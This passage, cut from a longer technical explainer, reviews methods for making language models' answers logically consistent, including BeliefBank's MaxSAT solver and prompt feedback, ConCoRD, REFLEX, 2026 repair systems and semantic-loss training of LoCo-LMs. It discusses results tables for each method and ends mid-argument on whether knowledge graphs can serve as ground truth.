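The outcome with the lowest total penalty is also the correct one. In this version the solver would have found it without the answer about trees, since Macaw was less confident in "vertebrate" than in "plant". But the solver can also keep a correct answer over a more confident wrong one if other answers depend on the correct one. Suppose Macaw's confidence that a pine is a vertebrate were 0.9. Without the tree answer, the solver would reject "plant", at a penalty of 0.8, and leave the pine a vertebrate. With the tree answer, rejecting "plant"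 still carries a penalty of 1.6, so the solver rejects "vertebrate" instead, at a penalty of 0.9.

A solver can also leave a contradiction in place, so consistency after repair can stay below 100%. If the rule separating plants from vertebrates had a weight of only 0.6, for example, keeping all three answers would give the lowest total penalty.

BeliefBank has about 147 labelled statements for each animal or plant, which allows roughly 10⁴⁴ combinations of true and false, but solvers don't try them one by one. Kassner and colleagues used Z3, a general-purpose solver, and don't report how long it took. Mitchell and colleagues used a different solver on the same dataset, and it took less than 4 milliseconds per question on average.

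### Reminding the model of earlier answers

The second repair method in BeliefBank, feedback, puts some of the stored answers into the prompt before the model answers a new question. For example, Macaw stopped answering that swallows have gills when the prompt included its earlier answer that swallows are not fish.

Kassner and colleagues added three stored answers to the prompt for each question, the number that worked best in their trials, and compared two ways of choosing them. One picks answers about the same animal or plant at random. The other uses the rules to find stored answers that the new answer could contradict. If the question is whether a poodle is an animal, a "no" would clash with the stored answers that a poodle is a dog and a mammal, so those two are good candidates. The system also checks what would clash with a "yes", and takes the three strongest clashes overall. If it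 finds no clash, it uses a random answer about the poodle.

In a 2023 talk, Kassner showed two more cases where this helped. Macaw answered that a newt is a bird, but changed its answer to "no" when given the context that a newt does not have wings. With that corrected answer as context, it no longer answered that a newt is a feathered animal.

Nobody knows exactly why showing a model its own earlier answers helps, given that it could already produce them. Kassner and colleagues speculate that the reminder directs the model's attention to the facts relevant to the question.

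Feedback applies to one new answer at a time and can't change old ones, whereas the solver evaluates all the stored answers together, including the earliest.

### What repair did to Macaw's scores

Kassner and colleagues asked the test questions in ten equal batches and ran the solver after each batch on everything stored so far. These are the scores after the last batch.

| System | F1 | Consistency |
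|---|---|---|
| Macaw alone | 69.3 | 72.5% |
| Feedback, random answers on the same topic | 77.8 | 72.3% |
| Feedback, relevant answers | 79.5 | 81.0% |
| Solver | 85.8 | 96.0% |
| Relevant feedback and solver | 86.6 | 97.0% |

Random reminders about the same animal raised F1 by 8.5 points but did not improve consistency. Using the rules to choose the reminders added only 1.7 points of F1 but nearly 9 points of consistency. This makes sense because the rules select the reminders that the new answer might contradict.

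As a check, the team also tried reminders about other animals and plants. With these, the model scored about 72 F1 and 74% consistency, which they report is not significantly different from Macaw alone. Still, 72 is almost 3 points above Macaw's F1 of 69.3, so part of the gain from feedback may come from extra text in the prompt, whatever its content.

The solver's F1 rose with every batch of answers, from 72.3 after the first batch, which was only 3 points above Macaw's. In the pine example, the answer about the tree protected "plant", and after only a tenth of the questions the solver has few such supporting answers. Feedback helped most in the middle of the run. Halfway through, the combined system led the solver alone by 3.5 points of F1, but by the end the lead was under a point, so feedback adds little for anyone who can wait until all the questions are in.

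The paper doesn't give precision or recall after repair. If recall stayed at Macaw's original 98%, an F1 of 86.6 would mean that accepted false statements fell from about 83 to about 28 per 100 true statements in the test.

Both scores are somewhat biased toward the solver. It minimizes violations of the same rules that the consistency score counts, so the 96% mainly shows that the solver works as designed. The rise in F1 is better evidence that the answers improved, although some of the reference answers also came from those rules.

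Two smaller experiments tested whether early corrections help later answers. In the first, the team collected Macaw's raw answers to all the questions, then asked every question again with relevant reminders chosen from the full set. F1 was 74.5, compared with 79.5 when the system built up its store gradually. The gradual version had fewer answers to choose reminders from, but the later answers had already benefited from feedback. In the second, which Kassner and colleagues call preliminary, a person corrected all the wrong answers left after the first batch, six on average, and the solver continued from there. Final F1 and consistency each rose by 2 points beyond the direct effect of the corrections.

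### How a rat became a cat

The solver can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. In the earlier example, it turned a rat into a cat by adding up penalties, the same process that led it to the right answer about the pine.

Suppose Macaw's answer that a rat is not a cat has confidence 0.8, and an exclusivity rule with a weight of 0.7 also rules out the rat being a cat. Changing the answer then carries a penalty of 1.5. Keeping it breaks the backward rules that lead from the rat's properties to a list including cats, such as "if X catches mice, X is a cat, or ...". If each broken rule adds 0.3, five give the same penalty as changing the answer, and with six the wrong answer has the lower penalty.

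Six weak clues would be a good reason to change an answer if they were independent. But a tail, fur, whiskers and four legs are almost a single clue, because most small mammals have all of them, and the solver counts that clue several times. The incomplete list in the backward rule about tails makes this worse. If it included rats, or any other class that Macaw accepted for the rat, the rat's tail would not count in favour of cats.

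Forward rules should provide some protection, since if the solver marked "a rat is a cat" as true, the rules would also require "a rat meows" to be true. This works only if the model denies that rats meow, and Macaw tended to accept false statements. The more cat properties Macaw wrongly attributed to rats, the smaller the solver's penalty for labeling a rat as a cat.

Lowering the weight of backward rules would prevent the error about the rat, but it would also reduce the solver's penalty for denying that a poodle is a dog. Kassner and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the number and weights of the rules, even after automatic tuning.

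Feedback has a different weakness, because its results depend on the order of the questions. Macaw denied that a poodle is a dog because its prompt included one of its own earlier answers, the false statement "a poodle is not a mammal". Once the system stores the new mistake, it can put that into later prompts too. Running the solver between batches reduces this risk, since it may correct the first error before the system uses it in a prompt.

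### Replacing the rules with a second model

BeliefBank can repair only what its rules cover, and someone has to prepare the rules. ConCoRD, which Mitchell and colleagues built in 2022, keeps the solver but gets the relations between answers from a natural language inference (NLI) model. Neither the language model nor the NLI model needs retraining.

A separate small model first turns each question into a statement, such as "a swallow is a fish". The NLI model then checks pairs of statements for entailment and contradiction. Each animal or plant has about 149 statements, which make about 22,000 ordered pairs. ConCoRD discards relations with low NLI confidence and passes the rest to a MaxSAT solver.

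The penalties depend on both models' confidence. If p is the probability that the question-answering model gives its answer, and q is the NLI model's confidence in a relation, the basic penalties are

flipping an answer: β × ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

breaking a relation: (1 − β) × ln(1 ÷ (1 − q))

where β sets how far to trust the answers over the relations. For the large version of Macaw, the value that worked best on held-out data was 0.753. Suppose Macaw is 80% confident that a swallow is a fish and even more confident that it is a bird. Dropping "fish" costs 1.04. If the NLI model is 90% sure that the two statements contradict each other, keeping both costs only 0.57 and the error stays. At 99%, keeping both costs 1.14, and the solver drops "fish".

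ConCoRD also adjusts the penalties for entailments to prevent another kind of wrong flip. "A sparrow is a bird" entails many statements, and Macaw might wrongly label a few of them false. The solver could then get the lowest total penalty by changing "A sparrow is a bird" to false, even if Macaw got most of the other statements right. The adjustment gives the best score to pairs in which both statements are true. It raised F1 from 90.9 to 91.4 for Macaw-large and from 88.6 to 93.1 for the 3-billion-parameter version.

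Mitchell and colleagues compared the inferred relations with BeliefBank's curated rules, using the same solver method for both.

| | Macaw-large F1 | Macaw-large consistency | Macaw-3B F1 | Macaw-3B consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 83.1 | 83.5% | 85.5 | 87.1% |
| Curated rules | 86.2 | 93.4% | 90.5 | 93.6% |
| Inferred relations | 91.4 | 92.0% | 93.1 | 94.7% |

The inferred relations gave better F1 than the curated rules for both models. The consistency scores are also surprising, because they measure how well the answers satisfy the curated rules. A solver using the NLI model's relations satisfied those rules about as well as a solver using the rules themselves, and slightly better for Macaw-3B.

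ConCoRD corrected 723 of Macaw-3B's answers but made 277 correct ones wrong, so more than one in four of its changes introduced an error.

### Why inferred relations might beat curated rules

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that detecting relations and filtering out the doubtful ones may work better here than rigidly following connections written in advance. A good reason to think so is that an NLI model can link "a robin is a bird" to "a robin can fly" without linking the same statements about penguins, which a single rule about birds can't do. The paper doesn't analyse exceptions, so it is unknown whether the model often did this.

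An NLI model may also help because it can compare any two statements, while BeliefBank has only 388 pairs of exclusive classes for catching the many false statements that Macaw accepted. If this wider coverage were the main advantage, contradictions should account for most of the improvement. An experiment with one type of relation removed supports this for one model but not for the other.

| Relations used | Macaw-large F1 | Macaw-3B F1 |
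|---|---|---|
| Both | 91.4 | 93.1 |
| Contradictions only | 89.2 | 86.5 |
| Entailments only | 82.7 | 91.7 |

For Macaw-large, using entailments alone left F1 slightly below the unrepaired score of 83.1, and nearly all the improvement came from contradictions. For Macaw-3B, the pattern was reversed. The paper doesn't explain why, and two models from the same family are too few to identify the reason.

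The comparison may also have been unfair to the curated rules. The paper lists settings tuned for the inferred relations and mentions no separate tuning for the curated ones. The curated rules raised Macaw-large's F1 by only 3.1 points, compared with 16.5 in BeliefBank's own experiment. The higher starting score explains some of the difference, and the final scores were almost equal, at 86.2 and 85.8. Still, one would expect the solver to reach a higher final score when it starts with better answers.

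A more specific problem is that Mitchell and colleagues tested ConCoRD on the same facts they had used to develop the converter, the small model that writes the statements. They trained it partly on half of BeliefBank's labelled facts, with their correct answers, and used the other half to decide when to stop training. During training, the converter received questions such as whether a poodle is a river, together with the answer "no", and learned to write "a poodle is not a river". In the test it always received the answer "yes", whatever Macaw had said. If it sometimes wrote the negative sentence anyway, it passed the correct answer on to the NLI model.

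Such leaks may have been rare, because about nine in ten of the converter's training examples came from another dataset and its task was to rephrase answers, not to judge them. But the curated rules don't depend on the converter's sentences, so any leak would have helped only the inferred relations. Training the converter without BeliefBank and repeating the test would show whether leaks affected the results, but the paper doesn't report doing this.

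In MemoryBank, an earlier student project mentored by ConCoRD's lead author, Li and colleagues also replaced BeliefBank's rules with an NLI model. Their best version improved on plain Macaw by about 6 points in accuracy and 5 in consistency, but none matched BeliefBank. The NLI models labelled many of the curated rules "neutral", so they failed to detect, for example, that being a dog entails having a nose. One of them also handled "not" poorly, assigning a probability of 0.876 that "an owl can fly" contradicts "a human is not a company".

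ConCoRD addresses these problems in two ways that MemoryBank does not. It gives the NLI model only positive statements, which avoids the trouble with "not", and it filters out weak relations, which Li and colleagues had proposed as a next step. These changes could account for much of the improvement, but the contrast suggests that the method is sensitive to details. Macaw-3B's F1 ranged from 89.2 to 93.1 depending on which NLI model ConCoRD used, and the best NLI model for BeliefBank was not the best for other datasets.

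### A model that writes its own rules

*Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) removed the outside source of rules. In its system, REFLEX, the language model Entailer supplies the answers, the reasons for them and the rules that connect the two. Entailer has 11 billion parameters and was trained to write and check explanations.

One of their examples asks which animal gives live birth, a giraffe or a spider. Asked separately, the model said that both do, and was more confident about the spider. REFLEX then works backwards from each option:

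1. It asks the model for statements that would together imply the option. For the giraffe, these are "mammals give live birth" and "a giraffe is a mammal".
2. It asks whether the model believes each statement, and how strongly it believes that they imply the option.
3. It looks for reasons behind those statements in the same way, up to five levels deep.
4. It adds the negation of each statement, such as "spiders do not give live birth", with a rule that exactly one of the pair should be true.
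5. It adds a rule that at least one option must be correct and, less strictly, that no more than one should be.

A MaxSAT solver then finds the set of labels with the lowest total penalty. In the example, it rejects the claim that spiders give birth to live young, and the chain of reasoning through "mammal" remains as an explanation of the answer "giraffe".

The negations in step 4 fill a gap in BeliefBank, which never queried Macaw with a negated statement. The gap matters for larger models too. The 2025 survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* repeats a finding that Llama-2 70B, a 2023 model, answered "true" both to whether an albatross is an organism and to whether it is not.

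REFLEX made the model's beliefs much more consistent and its answers hardly any more accurate.

| Dataset | Questions | Consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 339 | 87.0% → 96.1% | 79.4% → 79.9% |
| OBQA | 500 | 88.2% → 95.9% | 74.0% → 75.0% |
| QuaRTz | 784 | 85.7% → 96.6% | 80.2% → 80.0% |

The largest change in accuracy was on OBQA and amounts to five questions. Accuracy rose by 3.2 points on the development questions used to tune the settings, so some of that gain probably came from the tuning.

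The rules that the model wrote seem to account for less than half of the consistency gain. When the team hid them from the solver, consistency on the development questions fell from 96.1% to 93.8%. It fell further, to 90.4%, when they hid the links between statements and their negations, which keep the model from accepting both.

The lack of an accuracy gain fits the earlier worry about letting a model supply its own rules. Kassner and colleagues examined 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong. In about 30% of them, the model had failed to produce a rule it needed. For instance, REFLEX chose a lung over the liver as the organ a human cannot survive losing, because the model never generated the fact that people can live with one lung. In about another 30%, the solver failed to correct a false belief, either because the model was too confident in it or because there was too little evidence against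 it. Bad rules caused about 10% of the errors. For example, the model inferred that spiders use trickery from "some animals catch their prey with trickery" and "a spider is a kind of animal", which confuses "some" with "all".

An outside source could help most with the first two groups of errors. A person or a knowledge graph might have supplied the missing fact about lungs. But BeliefBank's larger gain in F1 doesn't prove that outside rules are better, because its test was simpler and its answer key came partly from the rules.

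REFLEX is also slow. Each question requires about 600 statements, and the model takes roughly two seconds to produce or score each one. The team estimated that a question would take 10 seconds if as much work as possible ran in parallel, and several minutes otherwise. The solver itself needs less than a millisecond. The team expected the method to work with newer models such as ChatGPT but had not tested it.

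### Repair in 2026

Recent repair systems no longer need a commonsense graph, and they work on newer models. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026) gave models short case files, such as a set of scheduling constraints, and asked roughly five related questions about each. The model could answer that a statement follows from the file, contradicts it, or is undetermined, a label with no equivalent in BeliefBank.

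After each answer, a solver checks whether all the answers so far can be true together. If not, it identifies a small group of answers that conflict, and the system asks the model to revise them. If two attempts fail, the system changes the latest answer to "unknown". BeliefBank's solver, by contrast, overrides the model's answers without asking again.

Repair raised the share of contradiction-free answer sets from 56% to 94% for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025. Accuracy on individual questions rose from 80% to 85%. Asking the model to reason step by step, without a solver, gave nearly the same accuracy (84%), but only 60% of the sets were consistent. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b showed the same pattern, with consistency rising from 52% to 92%. Good individual answers evidently don't guarantee a consistent set, at least in models of that generation. Salla and colleagues also warn that putting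 earlier answers into the prompt may amplify early errors, as happened with Macaw and the poodle.

In these tests, the case file supplies the rules, so a true conclusion follows from what the model has read. Conclusions drawn from commonsense rules are rarely that certain. The method also relies on the model to translate its answers into logic, and about 7% of the translations in a sample of 100 cases were faulty.

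*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) cites BeliefBank and ConCoRD as earlier approaches and describes a limit of checking statements in pairs. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cleo are each in one of two rooms. One source says that Ann and Bob are in different rooms, another says the same of Bob and Cleo, and a third says the same of Ann and Cleo. Any two of these claims can be true together, but all three cannot. A system that infers relations only between pairs, as ConCoRD does, would find no contradiction. The paper includes a proof that such sets of claims exist at larger sizes too.

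Their system, QXR, asks a language model whether a whole group of claims is consistent. If it isn't, QXR tests smaller groups until it finds a minimal conflict, one that would disappear if any single claim were removed. It then deletes as few claims as possible to break the conflicts it has found. They compared this with showing the model all of the roughly 30 claims at once and asking for the largest consistent subset. The table gives the F1 for keeping the right claims.

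| Model | VitaminC, all at once | VitaminC, QXR | FEVER, all at once | FEVER, QXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.1 | 97.6 | 98.9 | 96.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.7 | 98.1 | 89.7 | 98.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.4 | 97.5 | 97.6 | 98.5 |

The team added contradictions to two fact-checking datasets, VitaminC and FEVER. When models were given everything at once, they usually deleted too much. QXR fixed this in most cases, although Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly better without it on FEVER. The experiments provide little evidence about the three-room problem, because every planted conflict in VitaminC consists of just two claims and the team didn't run a pairwise system for comparison.

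QXR also has a more modest goal than BeliefBank. Given "a pine is a plant" and "a pine is a vertebrate", it may delete either claim, and the scoring accepts both repairs if they are equally small. He et al. write that "consistency should not be equated with truth". They suggest weighting each claim by its reliability, which would bring QXR closer to weighted MaxSAT.

All these systems leave the language model unchanged, so it will make the same mistakes when it is used without the solver. *Position* (2026) argues for making consistency part of the training objective instead.

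## Training a model to obey the rules

In 2024, two years before *Position* appeared, Calanzone and colleagues trained models on BeliefBank's rules. They call these models LoCo-LMs, short for logically consistent language models. Fine-tuning builds the rules into the model's weights, so the model needs no solver when it answers. ConCoRD's solver makes the answers within a batch agree with each other, but it can't guarantee that they agree with answers in another batch. Training could improve consistency both within and across batches, but it doesn't guarantee consistency in either case.

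### The semantic loss

Counting broken rules, as a consistency test does, gives training too little to work with. If a model goes from 10% to 40% confidence that a daffodil is mortal, its answer is still "no" and the count stays the same. The semantic loss uses the probabilities themselves, so it reflects small improvements. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, defined it, up to a constant factor, as

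loss = −ln(probability that the rule holds)

Take the rule "if a daffodil is a flower, a daffodil is mortal". Suppose the model gives "flower" a probability of 0.9 and "mortal" only 0.3. There are four possible cases:

| Flower | Mortal | Probability | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 | holds |
| true | false | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | broken |
| false | true | 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 | holds |
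| false | false | 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 | holds |

The rule holds with probability 0.27 + 0.03 + 0.07 = 0.37, or more simply 1 − 0.63, and −ln 0.37 is about 0.99. If p is the probability of the condition and q that of the conclusion, the loss for any such rule is

−ln(1 − p(1 − q))

The probability inside the logarithm is what ModelLog calls the satisfaction probability, before ModelLog applies its corrections. LoCo-LMs take p and q from the model's probability of answering "yes" to each question.

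Xu and colleagues showed that this is the only function, apart from a constant factor, that meets a short list of requirements. Logically equivalent rules, such as "if it is a flower, it is mortal" and "it is not a flower, or it is mortal", therefore always have the same loss. Penalties based on fuzzy logic, a common alternative, can change with the wording.

The loss is a poor measure of how well a trained model obeys its rules. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that one can't tell from a loss of 0.31 whether the result is good or bad for the data in question. Calanzone and colleagues therefore report consistency separately.

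The number of cases doubles with each extra statement in a rule, so listing them all soon becomes impractical. Calanzone and colleagues use software that converts a rule into a compact circuit, which a program can use to calculate the exact probability. On BeliefBank, converting a rule and computing its loss took 2.5 milliseconds.

### Why known facts have to stay fixed

A model can lower the loss in the daffodil example without learning that daffodils are mortal. If it raises the probability of "mortal" from 0.3 to 0.9, the loss falls from 0.99 to about 0.09. If it instead makes the wrong correction, lowering "flower" from 0.9 to 0.1 and leaving "mortal" at 0.3, the rule holds with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.93, and the loss falls slightly further, to about 0.07.

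Training favours different corrections depending on the model's initial confidence in each belief. Here the model is more confident that a daffodil is a flower (0.9) than that it isn't mortal (0.7), so a small increase in "mortal" lowers the loss more than an equal decrease in "flower". If it were more confident in the mistake than in the fact, training would push harder to lower its confidence in the fact than to correct the mistake. BeliefBank's solver similarly tends to change the answer with the lower confidence.

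Calanzone and colleagues solve this by adding known facts to the rule. If the training data says that a daffodil is a flower, the rule becomes "a daffodil is a flower, and if it is a flower, it is mortal". Only the first row of the table satisfies this, so the loss is

−ln(p × q) = −ln p − ln q

The loss starts at 1.31. Lowering the probability that a daffodil is a flower now raises the loss to 3.51, while raising the probability of "mortal" to 0.9 lowers it to 0.21.

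When the condition is fixed as true, the loss is the same as in ordinary training on two labelled statements, "a daffodil is a flower" and "a daffodil is mortal", with the rule supplying the second label. If the condition is known to be false, as in "a computer is a flower", the loss becomes −ln(1 − p) and the model learns nothing about the conclusion. *Position* also recommends, more generally, combining any consistency loss with training on correct answers so that the model can't settle on a trivial solution.

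### The independence assumption

Multiplying 0.9 by 0.3 assumes that the two truth values are independent given the model's internal state, which often describes uncertainty poorly. Suppose an unfamiliar word could name a bird or a tool. A model could reasonably give "it is a bird" and "it has feathers" a probability of 50% each, and treat them as either both true or both false. The rule that birds have feathers would then be certain to hold, but the formula gives it a probability of only 0.75 and a loss of 0.29.

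That loss reaches zero only if the model becomes certain either that the thing isn't a bird or that it has feathers. Training can therefore make a model more confident than it has reason to be. Calanzone and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can bias what the model learns. The assumption matters less when the condition is a known fact, because then there is no real uncertainty about it.

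### Results for Macaw

The training data in the 2024 experiment was the 1,072 facts that Kassner and colleagues had used to tune BeliefBank. These facts cover seven entities: an albatross, an adder, an ant, an ape, a cypress, a daffodil and a computer. Calanzone and colleagues separated the 796 facts that serve as conditions of rules from the 276 that appear only as conclusions. They trained the large version of Macaw on the conditions and the rules, withheld the labels of the other 276 facts, and then tested the model on BeliefBank's 85 other animals and plants.

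| System | Labelled facts used to train Macaw | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaw alone | none | 81 | 83% |
| ConCoRD | none | 91 | 91% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 796 conditions | 3 | 72% |
| LoCo-LM | 796 conditions | 96 | 99% |

The ordinary fine-tuning collapsed because about 90% of the facts were false, and the model learned to fit them by answering "no" to nearly everything. It also had no examples of true conclusions to counteract this. Its 72% consistency means little because the score covers only the rules whose conditions it still accepted. The LoCo-LM started from the same facts, but the rules gave it additional labels for whatever followed from each true condition, such as what "a daffodil is a flower" implies about daffodils.

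The comparison with ConCoRD gives the LoCo-LM an advantage, because it trained on labelled facts and on the same general rules that are used to calculate the consistency score. The high F1 on unfamiliar animals is more impressive, although some of the correct answers for those animals were also derived from the rules.

Calanzone and colleagues then gave both training methods a random share of all 1,072 facts, conclusions included.

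| Share of facts | Ordinary: F1 | Ordinary: consistency | LoCo-LM: F1 | LoCo-LM: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 72 | 82% | 81 | 92% |
| 10% | 91 | 90% | 89 | 93% |
| 75% | 97 | 98% | 95 | 98% |

With 75% of the facts, ordinary training does as well as training with rules because the model sees most of the conclusions directly. The lead in F1 had already disappeared by 10%, or about 107 facts. Calanzone and colleagues call training on the conclusions cheating, since the point was to infer them, but it is still a good method for someone who only wants a better model.

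Three quarters of the facts is about 804, close to the 796 conditions in the main experiment. With that many labels, ordinary training reached 97 F1 and 98% consistency, compared with the LoCo-LM's 96 and 99%. The rules seem to have helped mainly by providing labels for conclusions that nobody had labelled by hand. If so, it might work equally well to have a program apply the rules to the known facts and add the conclusions to ordinary training data, a simpler method that neither paper tests.

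A trained model is faster to use than one with a solver. It answered all the BeliefBank questions in 2,405 seconds, compared with 3,669 for ConCoRD. Training took another 2,124 seconds, so the trained model would have taken less time in total by the end of a second full run.

### Results for Llama 2

In the 2025 paper, Calanzone and colleagues moved to Llama 2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023. They trained three versions of the 7-billion-parameter model. One learned only that a statement and its negation need opposite answers, one learned only the if-then rules with known conditions fixed, and one learned both.

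In the table, "implication" is the share of rules the model obeys, counting only rules whose condition is true. "Reverse" covers the same rules read backwards, such as "if a daffodil is not mortal, it is not a flower". "Negation" is the share of statements for which the model gives opposite answers to the statement and its negation. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, here from Wikipedia, so lower is better. The other scores are averages over four pairs of answer words, such as "yes" and "no".

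| Model | F1 | Implication | Reverse | Negation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 27 | 45% | 47% | 34% | 52.3 |
| Llama 2 7B, prompted to reason step by step | 52 | 64% | 67% | 40% | 52.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 47 | 69% | 81% | 13% | 44.9 |
| 7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 21 | 42% | 30% | 10% | 116.9 |
| 7B LoCo-LM, negation only | 22 | 50% | 72% | 48% | 62.2 |
| 7B LoCo-LM, implication only | 98 | 98% | 52% | 1% | 67.2 |
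| 7B LoCo-LM, both | 75 | 79% | 84% | 82% | 62.2 |

The version trained on both kinds of rule beat the untrained 70-billion-parameter model on every measure except perplexity. The same training also raised the F1 of a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, from 45 to 73 and its negation score from 42% to 80%.

Training on implication alone gave the best F1, but the resulting model gave a statement and its negation the same answer 99% of the time. Since it got nearly all the positive statements right, it had probably learned to ignore the word "not". Obeying one kind of rule evidently doesn't make a model logical in general. Calanzone and colleagues recommend training on all the kinds together when in doubt.

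Scores also depended heavily on the answer words, which the averages don't show. The version trained only on negation scored 92% when it had to answer "true" or "false" and 100% with "yes" or "no", but 1% with "correct" or "incorrect" and 0% with "right" or "wrong". The training used two pairs of answer words, presumably the two that worked. This version had learned to answer particular prompts, which is a weak basis for saying it had a belief about daffodils. The version trained on both kinds of rule was much steadier, with negation scores from 76% to 91%.

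The Llama baseline, trained with ordinary fine-tuning, had labels for all the facts, including the conclusions, but scored only 14 F1 on the facts it was trained on. Macaw had reached 97 on both its training and test entities with three quarters of those labels. Something probably went wrong in training the Llama baseline, so beating it is weak evidence that the semantic loss helps.

Calanzone and colleagues conclude that their training does not harm fluency, but their results for Llama 2 show some harm. Perplexity rose from 52.3 to between 62 and 67, an increase of 19% to 28%, though ordinary fine-tuning did far more damage. For Llama 3.1, the paper lists a perplexity of 78.22 both before and after training. An exact match to two decimal places is unlikely for a model whose weights have changed, so one of those figures may be a mistake.

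### Transfer to other datasets

A separate Llama 2 model, trained on rules about six ConceptNet concepts such as "dog" and "car", did better on subclasses of those concepts. Its F1 rose from 21 to 72 and its implication score from 41% to 80%, but its reverse score fell from 84% to 59%. The test included only facts that a subclass shares with its parent, so part of the gain could come simply from the model answering "yes" more often.

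The results on EntailmentBank give more reason to suspect this. EntailmentBank contains chains of school-science statements, such as "the ice melts" and "the ice undergoes a phase change". Without further training, the BeliefBank model trained on implication obeyed 98% of the rules in these chains, however long the chain. The original Llama 2 obeyed 87% of the rules in the shortest chains but only 63% in the longest.

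But every statement in this test is true, and a model that accepts everything can't break any of the rules. When the trained model had to answer "yes" or "no", it answered "yes" to 2,557 of the 2,635 statements and "no" to none. The rest of its answers were invalid. Its near-perfect score is therefore poor evidence that it learned to reason about melting ice. The version trained on both kinds of rule sometimes answered "no", and it scored only 68% to 69%, which is worse than the original model on short chains and better on long ones.

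### Later work and an earlier proposal

Training on facts alone doesn't reliably teach a model how the facts are related. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) describes fine-tuning small models on the time or position of each object in a set. The models often failed to use what they had learned when asked to compare two objects. This is a reason to train on the relations as well.

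One approach is to put facts from a knowledge graph into the training examples. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* describes work by Ghosh and colleagues (2025), who gave models the relevant part of a graph as context and fine-tuned them to check claims containing "and", "or" and "if".

By 2026, several teams were using graphs to calculate rewards for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and training reinforces those that score highly. In *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026), each multiple-choice question comes with a correct answer and a path of triples that leads to it. *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (2026) applies the idea to a neuroscience graph. A correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, and the model gets a bonus for reasoning that follows the path, but only if its answer is correct.

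*Repair Before Reinforce* (2026) bases its bonus on the share of the path's concepts that appear in the model's written reasoning. For a path from "poodle" through "dog" to "tail", reasoning that mentions only poodles and tails covers two thirds of the concepts. The model gets no bonus after a wrong answer, so it can't earn points just by listing relevant words, and a further penalty discourages repetition. The formula measures which concepts the model mentions, not whether it combines them validly. For example, the invalid inference "A poodle has a tail, so it is a dog" covers the whole path. The semantic loss is stricter in this respect because it depends on which combinations of true and false a rule allows.

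*ChainEdit* (2025) uses rules for knowledge editing, which changes particular facts in a trained model. When someone edits one fact, the rules identify others that should change with it. The system first has the language model rate each rule, and keeps only those rated "true" or "usually true". One example is that if B is A's father, then A's mother is B's spouse. This is false for unmarried and divorced parents, so even a rule with a good rating can introduce errors into related facts after an edit.

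The idea of training on general rules is older than LoCo-LMs. Mousavi and Termehchy (2023), in *Towards Consistent Language Models Using Declarative Constraints*, proposed borrowing the rules that database designers write to describe valid data, such as "every employee is a person". A model could represent each class as a region in space, and training would keep the region for "employee" inside the one for "person". They also suggested finding and correcting the part of a model that represents a faulty rule, which could be quicker than correcting every fact the rule affects. Their experiments tested neither idea and only made Llama 2 include given keywords in a sentence, by changing the prompt or restricting its choice of words. Calanzone and colleagues went further by training models on rules about the world.

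### What a false rule does

Suppose the rules included "if X is a snake, X lays eggs". This is a reasonable generalization, but adders, one of the seven training entities, give birth to live young. With "an adder is a snake" fixed as true, the loss falls as the model becomes more confident that adders lay eggs, so training would teach this error even to a model that originally had the right answer.

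BeliefBank's solver can break a rule such as "snakes lay eggs" if the model is confident enough that adders don't lay eggs. The LoCo-LM loss has no separate weight for each rule and reaches zero only when the rule is certain to hold, so it enforces "snakes lay eggs" as strictly as "snakes are animals".

A rule can also cause errors when every training example of it is true. The only bird among the seven entities is the albatross, which can fly, so the training data doesn't show that "birds can fly" has exceptions. The model could therefore infer that penguins fly, as in the cockerel example. Penguins and cockerels are among the 85 test entities, but the papers don't give results for individual animals.

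The best evidence on the effect of wrong rules comes from image and text classifiers. In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models write the rules for 18 tasks, then used those rules in a semantic loss. One set of rules was too strict, allowing only 2% of the valid combinations of labels. Training with it lowered consistency with the correct rules by 23 percentage points and F1 by 5 points, compared with training without rules. On another task, two sets of rules were too permissive, allowing 1.75 times as many combinations as they should have, but consistency still rose slightly.

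"Birds can fly" is too strict in this sense, because it excludes the true combination of being a bird and being unable to fly. Leaving the rule out would only make the constraints more permissive. The result suggests dropping doubtful rules before training, although it rests on a single bad set of rules. The danger could be greater for LoCo-LMs, because the semantic loss is their only training loss. The classifiers were trained on correct labels at the same time, which worked against the bad rules. A correct label for "an adder lays eggs" would not help if that fact were among the conclusions held back from training.

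To remove a false rule from a solver, a developer only has to delete it from the list, and the next run applies the remaining rules to the model's original answers. After training, the rule no longer exists as a separate item. The Llama versions used LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones, so a developer can discard the additions. But this removes all the rules at once, and keeping the good ones means training again, which takes about 35 minutes for a model as small as Macaw. Finding the rule responsible may take much longer, since a wrong answer about penguins could come from a rule about albatrosses or from something the model read before it saw any rules. Calanzone and colleagues also warn that someone could deliberately train a model on false rules to steer it towards chosen conclusions.

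## Whether a knowledge graph can serve as ground truth

Neither a solver nor a training loss can discover that "snakes lay eggs" is false of adders. Both take the rules as given, and so does any test that counts broken rules. Using a knowledge graph in this way relies on an argument that goes roughly as follows:

1. The graph's rules are true.
2. The rules cover the beliefs that matter.
3. So a model that breaks a rule is wrong about something.
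4. So making a model obey the rules makes it more accurate.

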